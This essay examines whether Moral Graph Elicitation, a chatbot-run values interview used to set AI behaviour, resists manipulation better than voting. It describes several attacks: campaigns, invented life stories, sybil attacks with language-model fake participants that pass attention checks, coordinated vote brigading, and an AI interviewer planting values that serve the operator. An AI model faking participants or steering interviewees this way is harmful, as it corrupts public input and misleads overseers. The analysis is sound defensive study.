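# Can a values interview and a moral graph resist manipulation better than voting?

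## What are values cards and moral graphs, and why are they said to resist manipulation?

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a procedure for asking the public how an AI system should behave. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult question a user might ask an AI assistant, then summarises what the participant cares about in a short text called a values card. Participants then judge which cards show more wisdom about the question, and these judgements link the cards into a network called the moral graph. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, tried the procedure, then called Democratic Fine-Tuning, with 500 Americans in 2023. They argue that it resists slogans and factional pressure better than voting does.

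That matters because political movements, advertisers and the AI company itself could all gain by capturing a public process that sets AI behaviour. A company that trains an AI assistant gives it default behaviour, which reaches every user who does not ask for something else. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was aware of the problem when it first funded experiments of this kind. Its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for trials with at least 500 participants each. The call listed manipulation by special interest groups among the things that undermine democratic processes, and included measures against trolling and fake accounts in its review criteria. The programme drew nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and the Democratic Fine-Tuning team was among the ten winners.

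OpenAI did not intend those first experiments to bind it, but public input has since begun to change the rules for real models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked about 1,000 people to rank possible chatbot replies and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then adopted some of the changes that the comparison suggested. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it is still investing in mechanisms for public input. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly on AI, independent of both laboratories and national governments.

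Policymakers in organ allocation already face this problem. They have asked the community which considerations should count for more and turned the answers into numerical weights. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that this invites strategic answers, and cites a classic theorem that any reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. MGE's designers hope to avoid this problem by changing what they ask people for.

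### What counts as a value

The procedure depends on a narrow definition of values, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) borrow from the philosopher Charles Taylor in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Being open is only a means to having dinner, but the person wants to honour intimacy for its own sake, so it counts as a value.

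That is still too loose for a chatbot to write down, so they sharpen it by asking what a person pays attention to when choosing, and call each such thing an attentional policy. The procedure tries to drop purely practical policies, like checking the opening hours, and keeps those the person regards as part of living well, known as constitutive policies. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists one such set under a title and a short summary. In a talk that shares the paper's title, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord tells the audience to ignore the card's title and summary, which a model generates, and to look at the list.

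One card from the trial, Igniting Curiosity, shows how much values cards differ from the answers people usually give when asked about their values. It belongs to a scenario in which a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, because he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. The card directs ChatGPT's attention to moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

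A preference on the same question might be for a reply that recommends taking the computer away over one that does not. This records a choice but not the reason for it. A rule might be "no screens until the homework is done", which settles one situation but gives no guidance for the next. A slogan might be "children need discipline", which mostly shows which side the speaker is on. Two parents who disagree about the computer could both recognise the card as something they care about, which is what the designers want.

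Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a Christian girl who asks ChatGPT whether to have an abortion. A card might replace "pro-choice" with the question of whether the assistant can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and "follow the word of the religious leader" with whether it can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. They count a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, and they expect the search for attentional policies to uncover the values behind such statements.

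Part of the resistance therefore comes from how a value is defined. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post that preceded the trial, gives "white supremacy" as an example of something that does not count as a value. The interviewer is supposed to look for a motive behind it that others can relate to, such as protecting one's community, and to get the participant to agree that this was the underlying concern. In MGE, whoever writes the interviewer's instructions decides what counts as a value.

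### From interview to moral graph

The organiser, who runs the process, begins with a scenario, which is a situation where it is unclear how the AI should respond. Two of the trial's three scenarios concerned parenting and abortion, and the third was a request to describe the weapons that the January 6th rioters used.

Each participant picks a scenario and tells the AI interviewer what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. In the trial, the interviewer was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, following a prompt written by the designers. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If the participant is stuck, it can ask for a personal story of living by the value, or for someone the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to. The interviewer is also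 instructed to check that the things the participant pays attention to matter in themselves. The card is then drafted using a separate prompt, and the participant can ask for changes until it looks right.

Different people often care about the same thing, so the system merges duplicate cards. It searches a pool of accepted cards for lists of attentional policies close in meaning to the new one, and a language model then decides whether two cards describe the same value. The stated test is strict: someone who followed one list would have to attend to exactly the same things as someone who followed the other, and the person behind either card would have to feel that the other fully captured what they cared about. When the system finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits, so some people approve a card drafted from a stranger's interview. Klingefjord and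 colleagues later found that 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

To relate the cards to each other, the designers ask whether moving from one value to another would be a gain in wisdom. They preferred this to counting votes for each card because values depend on circumstances and people revise them as they learn. Averaging, in their words, would choose "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". On their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, having learned to choose by A, the person no longer needs B there. For example, A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B against other concerns.

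Few people could apply that definition without help, so a language model writes transition stories. It groups cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of one another, then works through a chain of prompts about what both values are about, what became clearer about the earlier one, and how each attentional policy changes as a result. In one story from the parenting scenario, the narrator moves from a card called Inspiring Discipline to one called Igniting Curiosity. The narrator used to push through routines and felt exhausted, then talked with a friend about astronomy and spent hours reading about it without having to force it, and concludes that curiosity is the more enjoyable and lasting route to growth.

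Each participant in the trial read three stories, which the software picked because they were close to the participant's own card. For each story, the participant answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in it had become wiser. These answers are the wisdom votes.

Where most voters agree on the direction and few disagree, the system draws a link (the papers call it an edge) from the less wise value to the wiser one. The link holds only for a stated context, such as "when motivation is an issue", and a language model writes the contexts too. The cards and links together form the moral graph. Formally, Klingefjord and colleagues describe MGE as a function

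MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

where S is the set of scenarios, U the participants, C the contexts, V the values and E the links. The organiser supplies everything on the left-hand side.

The designers pick the winning values with PageRank, a method first devised for ranking web pages, in which an item scores highly when high-scoring items point to it. They compare it to hiring, where PageRank is more like asking everyone for a referral to the best person they know and following the chain of referrals than asking everyone in the world to vote for the best candidate. Support for one value therefore passes in part to the values that other people consider wiser.

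### The 2023 trial

The team recruited its 500 participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies, and matched them to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 links. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants produced a values card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

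In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own card had a fair position in the graph, whether or not it ranked at the top. The team also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on Polis, a platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. MGE scored higher on every question the team considered relevant to legitimacy.

The participants had little reason to cheat. They were paid to take part, they had no stake in the result beyond curiosity, and no AI model was going to change right away because of it. OpenAI had funded the trial as a proof of concept, and Lowe was a researcher there for most of the work. The Meaning Alignment Institute's own account of the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, warns that satisfaction will probably fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike. When the 2024 paper came out,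 the team was still working on a model trained on a larger graph. In *Wise AI*, a funding request that raised $5,550, Klingefjord set out a plan to train an open-source one. The trial is therefore good evidence of how cooperative people experience the process, but it was not designed to show what happens when someone tries to manipulate the result.

### How much resistance the designers claim

An alignment target is a set of values in a form that can steer a model's training. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues call a target robust if "a resourceful third party" would find it hard to influence. They mention hackers, tyrants who persuade or threaten, and plutocrats who pay for alterations. But the paper covers only persuasion, factionalism and ideological battles, and leaves hacking and sophisticated bad actors to later work. A footnote limits the scope further to "well-meaning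 ideological actors", such as people who repeat a slogan about an issue they have not thought much about, and adds that malicious actors "will require other measures".

Within those limits, the authors argue that people learn what to attend to by acting on a value regularly, so a rousing speech can give listeners a phrase but not the experience behind it. That phrase is not much help when the interviewer asks what they noticed in a choice of their own. The authors make the modest claim that such values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate". They add that the wisdom votes give further protection, because the winning cards tended to be less ideological than the answers people started from. Their evidence is that participants whose opening answers sounded ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. That bears on whether sincere partisans feel cheated by the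 interview, but it falls well short of the definition because it doesn't test manipulation by a resourceful third party.

The paper also acknowledges that GPT-4, which writes the transition stories, may favour some values over others. It calls for more work to determine how far a convincing story can sway the voters.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report made broader claims about resistance to manipulation. On manipulation by AI companies, the institute argues that outsiders can audit how each conversation became a card, that the whole process can leave an audit trail, and that a readable graph makes it harder for a company to overemphasise a value that suits its business. On third parties, it argues that a marketing slogan, an "aspirational vision" or a new social norm is unlikely to reach the graph, because the interviewer keeps asking what people care about underneath.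 The team published its code, its data and an explorer for the graph, so outsiders have some material to audit. But the report supports both claims by reasoning alone, with no test involving a staged campaign or an insider trying to bias the result.

In a design post two months earlier, the same team at the Meaning Alignment Institute was warier. It predicted that when a question sets one group's interests against another's, users "will try to get past these filters" by putting forward values chosen to win and by calling their own side's value the wiser one. The team hoped that this would show up as cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and proposed removing the links and votes around any it found. The trial graph contained only one small cycle, as one would expect if participants were honest, but also if they had nothing to fight over. A cycle also depends on opposing votes,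 so a coalition that met no organised opposition would leave none.

The post also describes a danger called "Leading the Witness". The chatbot that helps people organize their thoughts might supply them with values they do not hold, or even plant values that serve whoever runs the system.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that all three designers co-wrote, makes the claim more confidently, describing the values that MGE produces as "non-ideological, robust to distortions". It contrasts them with free text, where a contributor can write "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" and leave the meaning to whoever controls the framing. A table in the paper describes the wider family of methods that includes MGE as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

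### Where an attacker could act

Before the interview starts, a campaign spreads a phrase or a moral idea among people who will later take part in good faith and bring it with them. The designers have thought about this route of manipulation most.

A participant can also answer insincerely, inventing a personal history that will produce the desired card and then voting on the stories to influence the result. This is a form of strategic participation. In a sybil attack, one actor does this many times through fake identities, and can now use language models to play the fake participants. Paid recruitment through a panel like Prolific makes such attacks somewhat harder. They would be easier on an open website, which is closer to the mass participation that the designers eventually want.

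The AI interviewer can distort the outcome even without an attacker, because it chooses the follow-up questions and drafts the card that the participant is asked to approve. The organiser has more scope to distort it, because they choose the scenarios, participants, models, prompts and the thresholds at which votes become a link, and can make all these choices before the first interview.

Lastly, coordinating votes takes no skill at self-description. A group of real people (a tactic usually called brigading) or of fake accounts can agree on how to answer when certain stories appear. With enough members voting on those stories, the group could create a link, block one, or raise a favoured card in the ranking, whatever its members said in their interviews.

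## Does asking for personal reasons filter out slogans?

A campaign can spread a slogan to millions of people within weeks, and an opinion poll will record it as each person's own view. The MGE interview uses a conversation instead, on the theory that people can't get through one just by repeating a slogan.

### How the interview handles a slogan

Klingefjord and colleagues call the interviewer's four lines of questioning Similar Choices, Underlying Good, The User's History and Role Models. Suppose a participant answers the abortion scenario with "her body, her choice". The slogan doesn't describe what the participant looks for when choosing, so the interviewer would usually begin with Similar Choices, which makes them think of a real choice. If the participant falls back on the slogan or gets stuck, the interviewer can use the other three to ask about the good behind a rule, a personal story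 or someone they admire.

All four questions turn the conversation from abortion policy to what one person noticed in a particular situation. The designers are looking for what they call meaningful choices, where some options seem nobler or more fulfilling than others and the decision bears on what kind of person someone is. In its account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that the slogan "her body, her choice" might rest on an acknowledgement that people have to live with their decisions.

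The interview could also separate people who repeat the same slogan for different reasons. In an example from Klingefjord and colleagues, someone who thinks flat organisations are good and hierarchies bad might care about hearing out people with little power, or might think that large hierarchies are inefficient. A vote on flat organisations would count these as the same opinion, while two interviews should produce two cards. But Klingefjord and colleagues add that people also take up ideologies because of peer pressure or because they like having a shared cause, and in those cases no underlying value matches the slogan.

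The institute concedes this in a footnote, and says that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The interviewer therefore has no real way to turn anybody away, and a person who arrives with an empty phrase leaves with a card about some other concern. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that 97% of participants reached a card. The figure shows that GPT-4 could keep almost any conversation going until it had something to write down, but it would be just as high if the model had supplied much of the content itself, a possibility discussed in the section on the AI interviewer. Some participants had presumably given little thought to abortion advice or to the weapons at the Capitol, yet only about 15 of the 500 finished without a card.

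### The test in the 2023 trial

The team ran one test of how ideology affects the process. They reasoned that people with strong ideological motives might find the interview dishonest, as if it were trying to convert them to another cause, and would then be less satisfied with their cards.

The team had a language model rate how ideologically motivated each participant's opening answer was, from 1 to 5. The prompt listed three signs: the answer echoes political slogans or talking points and ignores the specifics of the question, it passes strong judgement on how other people live, or it tries to persuade the reader. The team sorted the answers into not ideological, slightly ideological and very ideological, then compared the groups' responses to the survey question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you ..." They found no correlation between the ideology rating and these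 responses, and took this as some evidence that the strategy works.

The result is weak evidence about whether the interview removed anyone's slogans. The team rated what people wrote before the interview and asked how they felt afterwards, but didn't rate the cards. The most ideological participants would also have been satisfied, perhaps more so, with cards full of reworded slogans. Running the same prompt on the finished cards would have been a more direct check.

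The correlation was also based on little variation, because 89.1% of all participants felt well represented. And the rating partly measures tone. "Make sure she knows all her options" and "make sure she knows who would help her with the baby" could both come from a campaign, but both would probably get a low score.

The trial did not expose participants to a campaign. They were Americans using phrases they already knew in 2023, and the team did not track where those phrases came from. The trial also had no comparison group that filled in a card without the interview, so we cannot tell how much of the result is due to the questions, the format of the card, or the politeness of paid participants.

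The team's two comparison studies on Polis come closest to providing a group that wasn't interviewed. One used the abortion scenario and started the discussion with 25 opening answers from the MGE trial, written before the chatbot asked any follow-up questions. The team could have learned something about what the interview removes by comparing the statements that did well on Polis with the cards that did well in the moral graph. But they used the studies mainly to compare how legitimate each process seemed to participants.

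The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values, a small sign that partisanship survives the interview. People with different lives will notice different things, so this isn't a failure, but it means that a values card can still lean towards one side even when it contains no slogan.

### Do people really prefer the wiser value?

The designers see the wisdom votes as further protection against rhetoric. After the process, they showed participants their own card next to two neighbours from the graph, one that voters had judged wiser and one less wise. In an appendix on ideological rhetoric, Klingefjord and colleagues write that 89% of the people whose value was judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own.

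The main text of the same paper instead gives 89% as the share of participants who agreed that their own card had ended up in a fair position. Edelman and colleagues cite the trial as showing that 89% found both the process and the output fair. Of these three claims, the question participants answered, as the main text reports it, supports only the one about position. A participant can accept that their card came second, because that is how people voted, and still think it is the better value.

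It would be impressive if most partisans really gave up their own value for a less ideological one. Klingefjord and colleagues offer one example, the participant whose opening answer was rated most ideological in the abortion scenario and whose interview they print in full. That participant's card joined a religious branch of the graph, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. The researchers regard this as less ideological than what the participant began with, and many believers would agree. But a Christian who thinks scripture has already settled the matter could see the appeal to personal conscience as taking the other side.

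The survey question has another weakness. To judge whether a position was fair, participants had to see where other people's votes had put the cards, so some of the 89% may have gone along with the majority. That would be a kind of social pressure, which the designers hope values cards make less effective.

### Does giving reasons soften partisan views?

Participants cast their wisdom votes within minutes of the interview, so it matters whether the interview has changed how strongly they hold their positions. Psychologists have tested a similar question.

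Earlier research had found that people think they understand everyday objects, such as toilets and combination locks, until they have to explain how they work. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues suspected that strong political opinions rest on the same illusion. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), they asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then to explain how two of them work. Ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Views also became slightly milder among the 87 people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, with the average falling from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme).

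The second experiment is more relevant to MGE because it compared explaining a policy with giving reasons for supporting or opposing it. Of the 112 people in the analysis, the 47 who explained how the policies work again became more moderate, while the 65 who listed reasons for their position did not change it on average. Those whose reason was only a judgement of the policy seem to have become more extreme. Fernbach and colleagues think that explaining a mechanism makes people face what they don't know, whereas people can give reasons based on values, hearsay or general principles without knowing much.

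In a third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group. Among those who began with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained the policy.

The MGE interviewer asks about values and personal experience, which is closer to listing reasons. So even if the original study is right, there is little reason to expect the interview to make anyone's political views more moderate.

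The study's main finding also failed to replicate. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They preregistered all three replications, publicly fixing their plans before collecting the data. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance. The replications did reproduce an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly.

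Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found the reverse of the original effect, with people taking more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy. They studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong in the aftermath of the city's political conflict, and chose more controversial issues than the original study. MGE's scenarios are divisive by design, so this result may be the better guide to how its participants would react.

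*Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* provides some evidence on the other side. In a similar explanation task about the pandemic, people whose confidence in their own understanding fell more tended to become more moderate about restrictions. But this is a correlation between two changes in the same people, and it could hold even if the task had no effect on the average view.

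None of these experiments used anything like the MGE interview, which moves from the policy to the participant's life. The designers also don't need people to become more moderate. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use in its reply about abortion while still disagreeing about abortion. The experiments are more relevant to the next step, where participants judge which of two cards is wiser. Participants who are as partisan after the interview as before have just as much reason to favour their side's card, if they can tell which it is, and they may now feel more certain that they are right.

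### What if a campaign changes what people notice?

All of this assumes that a campaign supplies only words, but a long campaign can also change what people do. The designers' main argument is that a rousing speech can't instil a value, because people learn a value by acting on it regularly. By the same logic, a campaign that gets people to act on a value regularly can instil it.

Suppose a company that makes educational games wants parents to be relaxed about screens. It uses workshops, app reminders and diaries to encourage them to watch for the moment when a child's face lights up at the computer. After a year, a parent really does look for those moments. When the MGE interviewer asks about the habit, the parent can describe similar choices, explain the good behind it, tell a true story and name another parent who does it well. The result would be a card much like Igniting Curiosity, which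 did well in the trial. None of the four strategies involves asking where a value came from, so the interviewer could not tell this parent from one who had learned the same thing by watching their own child. Nobody has lied, so this is a different problem from the invented stories in the next section.

It's not obvious that this counts as manipulation. Churches, teachers and social movements also change what people notice, and much of what we call moral progress happened that way. The moral graph is meant to capture such learning. But Klingefjord and colleagues hold a rival method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to a stricter standard. In this common way of training chatbots, paid workers compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model on their choices. They say this method is usually not robust to manipulation, partly because a third party could sway the workers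 by influencing the political climate. The people MGE interviews are exposed to the same political climate.

Several findings suggest that campaign content can turn into sincere conviction. Kodapanakkal et al. (2022) found that messages presenting an issue in moral terms can persuade people and also make them see the issue as a moral one, and warn that such messages may entrench divides. Such a campaign would prepare its audience well to answer an interviewer who asks what they value for its own sake.

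In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers gave people false feedback about their answers to a political survey, suggesting that they were more open-minded than they had said. Participants then saw themselves as more open to the competing candidates, at least for the moment. The researchers think that people look at their own answers and work out what their reasons must have been. If so, someone who has absorbed a campaign's position could sincerely find stories from their life that fit it. The study concerned candidates and the shift was short-lived, so it only hints at what might happen in a values interview.

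According to the abstract of a symposium talk, *The Cost of Conviction*, people who think about an issue in terms of sacred values are less willing to compromise and more vulnerable to outrage than people who think about consequences. This raises a related worry about MGE's framing, which also moves people away from outcomes and towards what matters for its own sake. The parallel is loose, though, because a sacred value typically tells people what they must or must not do, while a values card lists things to look out for, and the interviewer is supposed to ask what lies behind a rule.

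The designers have two decent replies to the campaign objection. First, the interview at least makes a campaign more expensive, because changing the habits of thousands of people takes far more time and money than spreading a phrase. Second, a card still has to win wisdom votes, many of them from people the campaign never reached. If our games company had persuaded only one parent in fifty, the other forty-nine could still judge that its value was not the wiser one. This second protection weakens as the campaign grows, because a campaign that shapes a large share of the cards also shapes a large share of the voters.

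This would not be hard to test. A team could recruit participants, show a random half of them campaign material for several weeks, and then put everyone through MGE. If the half who saw the material expressed the campaign's value more often, or voted for it more often, the designers would know how much influence gets through. A third group, who saw the campaign but voted on plain statements, would show whether MGE resists the campaign better than an ordinary vote.

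### Are structured values harder to capture than free text?

Edelman and colleagues make a more general argument for the format by comparing three ways of recording what people care about. The simplest is a ranking of preferences, but if someone ranks career ahead of relationships, the ranking doesn't show whether that reflects ambition or social pressure. Free text lets people say more, but it puts no limits on what they write. The third way, which Edelman and colleagues propose, is to use thick models of value, which limit what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. They compare this to a programming language's type system, which restricts the form of data but not its content.

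Such a model can limit what counts as a value in four ways. It can restrict the topic or format, for example by accepting only what people regard as part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". It can require a link to real situations and practices. It can test whether the value holds up from many standpoints, as honesty tends to. Or it can require that the value improve on another one, by correcting an error or by showing how to balance two concerns. MGE mostly relies on the format of its cards and on the improvements that participants vote for.

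The complaint about free text has some merit. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used Polis to draw up principles for a model from public input, a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Klingefjord and colleagues list some of the resulting statements. One is that the AI should actively address historical injustices and systemic biases, and another is that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. In American politics, these read like the positions of opposing sides, and the first could be a campaign slogan. Neither gives a model much idea of what to look for in a conversation, whereas a values card would at least require someone to say what they meant.

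But there is little evidence that cards resist capture. Edelman and colleagues cite four earlier works, including the 2024 MGE paper, to support their claim that free-text methods often fill up with ideological markers. Their main example of the alternative is the same 2023 trial, with its satisfied participants and 89% figure. They report no experiment that tests the same campaign against both formats.

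The comparison with a type system also makes the check on cards sound stricter than it is. A compiler rejects programs that break fixed rules. In MGE, a language model following a prompt decides whether something is a value, then writes the card in ordinary language. "Abolish the police" would not pass, but a card that looks for "moments when neighbours can settle a dispute without an officer" probably would. That card would still push a model's answers in the direction the campaign wanted. The designers could fairly call it a success, though, because the new wording is more specific and people who would never vote to abolish the police might agree with it.

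Edelman and colleagues want thick models to deal with the harder kind of campaign. One of their aims is to distinguish people who have reconsidered what is important, in a way they would endorse on reflection, from people whose values have drifted because of outside pressure or manipulation, and they think theories of moral learning can supply the test. But a values card lists what somebody pays attention to now and doesn't record how they came to do so. The parent in the games example would also sincerely endorse the change on reflection. Edelman and colleagues list a closely related problem among their open research questions, which is how to tell whether an AI agent that helps people think through their values is giving real moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

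## Can people or bots fake a value?

The parent in the games example truthfully described a habit that a company had spent a year teaching. A cheaper campaign could skip the teaching and pay people to claim they have the habit, or use a language model to invent a parent who claims it.

Klingefjord and colleagues expect inventing a value like this to be hard, because a liar has never acted on it and so doesn't know what people who hold it notice. A hospice nurse who is asked what she pays attention to when a family argues over treatment might mention the relative who has stopped talking, or whether the patient can hear. Someone who has never been in that room would probably say it's important to listen to everyone. Because the interviewer asks what people notice, the nurse and the outsider should end up with different cards.

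This is a good argument about honest people. But a process that set the behaviour of a widely used model would attract people willing to lie, so it matters whether the argument also applies to them.

### What faking would have to cost

No interview can make lying impossible, but to resist manipulation it has to make faking a value so much harder than giving a sincere one that producing many fakes isn't worth the trouble. If an honest participant spends 15 minutes and a liar spends 16, the interview has slowed both of them down without filtering out the liar.

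The interview is only part of what an attacker pays for. Roughly, for each fake participant who gets through,

cost = a/q + f − p

where a is the price of an account that passes the organiser's checks, q is the chance that the account gets into the process, f is the cost of completing the interview, and p is what the organiser pays participants. On an open website with no checks, a is close to zero, q is 1 and p is zero, which leaves only f. The interview format can raise only f. The other terms depend on how the organiser recruits people, and raising the price of an account would protect an ordinary opinion poll just as well.

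### How people fake job interviews

Job interviews are the closest human comparison, because candidates also have a reason to misdescribe themselves to an interviewer who asks about their lives. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion (2007) built a scale of this behaviour from six studies with 1,346 people. At the mild end, candidates embellish an answer or tailor it to the job. Further along, they invent or borrow experiences, leave out awkward facts, and flatter the interviewer. Over 90% of the undergraduate candidates faked in some way, and between 28% and 75% used methods closer to lying.

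Thirteen years later, Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020) still concluded in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* that most applicants fake to some degree. How much they gain from it is less clear. Levashina and Campion found that scores on their faking scale were related to getting a second interview or an offer, but Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tell me sweet little lies* that few studies had measured how much faking changes an interviewer's ratings.

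The most relevant result comes from an experiment by Levashina and Campion. Past-behaviour questions, which ask what a candidate did on a real occasion, were harder to fake than situational questions, which ask what they would do in an imagined one. This supports part of MGE's design, since the interviewer usually asks about similar choices and can ask for a personal story. But the scenario itself is hypothetical, and a participant who has no story can talk about someone they admire, so a liar can avoid their own past and invent that person.

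In the same experiment, follow-up questions increased faking, plausibly because each one hints at what the interviewer hopes to hear and gives the candidate another chance to say it. This is a problem for MGE, which relies on follow-up questions, because they help a liar who begins badly give better answers. Purdue University's summary of the research quotes Levashina as saying that interviewers "need to dig deeper", but the technique it describes is to ask specific questions about how applicants handled past situations.

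These results may not fully carry over. *Essays on faking in the employment interview*, Levashina's dissertation, tested question type and follow-up questions in a field experiment with only 151 structured interviews. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues reviewed 20 years of research on structured interviews and listed both topics among the eight that had drawn the most attention. This suggests that there is more research than one experiment, but it doesn't settle whether the results would hold in a chatbot interview.

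Another approach is to make applicants justify their answers with supporting details. In *Tell Me Some More*, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2012) studied this technique with 16,304 people in a real, high-stakes selection process, including how responses depend on an applicant's verbal ability and on whether anyone could verify the answer. Both factors are problems for MGE. Nobody can check what a participant noticed while helping a child with homework, as an employer can check a job history by calling a former manager. Participants can also use a language model to supply any verbal ability they lack.

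Levashina and Campion had earlier proposed that faking requires capacity, willingness and opportunity. Participants in the 2023 trial were not very willing to fake because they had nothing to win. People would be much more willing if the process decided how ChatGPT talks about abortion.

A job candidate has to beat other candidates, but the MGE interviewer turns almost nobody away, so a fake value only has to be good enough to become a card. In 2023, people had never seen such an interview, so they couldn't rehearse. In a second round, they could read the published graph first. Someone who wanted to back an existing card could paraphrase its attentional policies, and if the model judged the two lists equivalent, the system would merge the cards. Publishing the graph makes it easier to audit, but it also gives people who want to fake a value examples to copy.

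The team had no practical way to check what participants in the trial said about their own experience. To find people with relevant experience, it had a language model search the abortion interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The model found 60 such conversations, covering 20 distinct values, and the team took the statements at face value. This did no harm in a study where nobody had a reason to lie. Stated experience didn't give a participant extra votes, which is a sensible rule to keep, because rewarding it would give people a reason to invent it.

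### Can a language model invent a life?

A person who lies in an interview has to spend time making up details, but a program can automate this. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that invents people and fills in surveys as them. It reads each page, gives the question to a language model along with the fictional person's age, education, income, politics and earlier answers, and enters the reply. It can also imitate reading time, mouse movements and typing errors. Its instructions were about 500 words long and gave no guidance on particular questions.

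Researchers use attention checks, such as telling respondents to pick a certain answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood gave the program 20 such checks 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 attempts (99.8%). When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time. When Westwood set tasks that most people can't do, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing old computer code, the program nearly always declined.

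Westwood's consistency tests are closer to a values interview than attention checks are. Answering as an 88-year-old woman, the program reported three children but no time spent at children's sports, because hers had grown up. Its invented respondents with less schooling made more spelling mistakes. Westwood then told the program to favour one party in its answers while reporting its own party honestly. Its share of votes for the Republican presidential candidate went from 38% to 97% or 1%, depending on the instruction, while the mix of party members barely changed. This matters for MGE because the 2023 team matched its sample to the population on age, sex and politics, and a set of fake respondents could fit those quotas exactly and still all vote the same way.

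The program could name more state capitals than a typical person, and it refused to endorse some statements about wanting chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. Neither weakness would expose it in an MGE interview, which calls for a warm, thoughtful account of what someone cares about. Chatbots write such accounts readily.

The trial also contains some evidence that bots can fake a value. GPT-4 wrote transition stories, first-person accounts of changing values, and participants accepted many of them as plausible gains in wisdom. If a 2023 model could write a convincing account of living by a value for the designers, a current model can write one for an attacker.

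Attackers don't need an expensive model either. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three small open models on a survey they had built. They ran 600 attempts in about three hours on one machine, and in the completed surveys the models passed every attention check on the text and image pages. Many of the image questions were easy because the page's code described the pictures. When the team removed those descriptions, the text-only models fell to about chance on the image check. The team didn't change the text page because its questions, like all those in a values interview, had no right answers to hide.

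No one has published a test of a bot in an MGE interview. Such a test would be easy to run, since the team published its code. Researchers could have models play participants with assigned values, mix the transcripts with those of real people and ask human judges to tell them apart. If the judges could, the designers would have their first direct evidence that lived experience is detectable in an interview.

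### Are bots already answering surveys?

Survey researchers disagree about how many bots pass as people, which is a separate question from whether a bot can. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) designed tests to separate people from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Across seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, the platform MGE's designers used, and 40% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

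Researchers at Prolific and several universities reached a less alarming conclusion in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, they detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. The agents they detected looked like older, cruder bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people.

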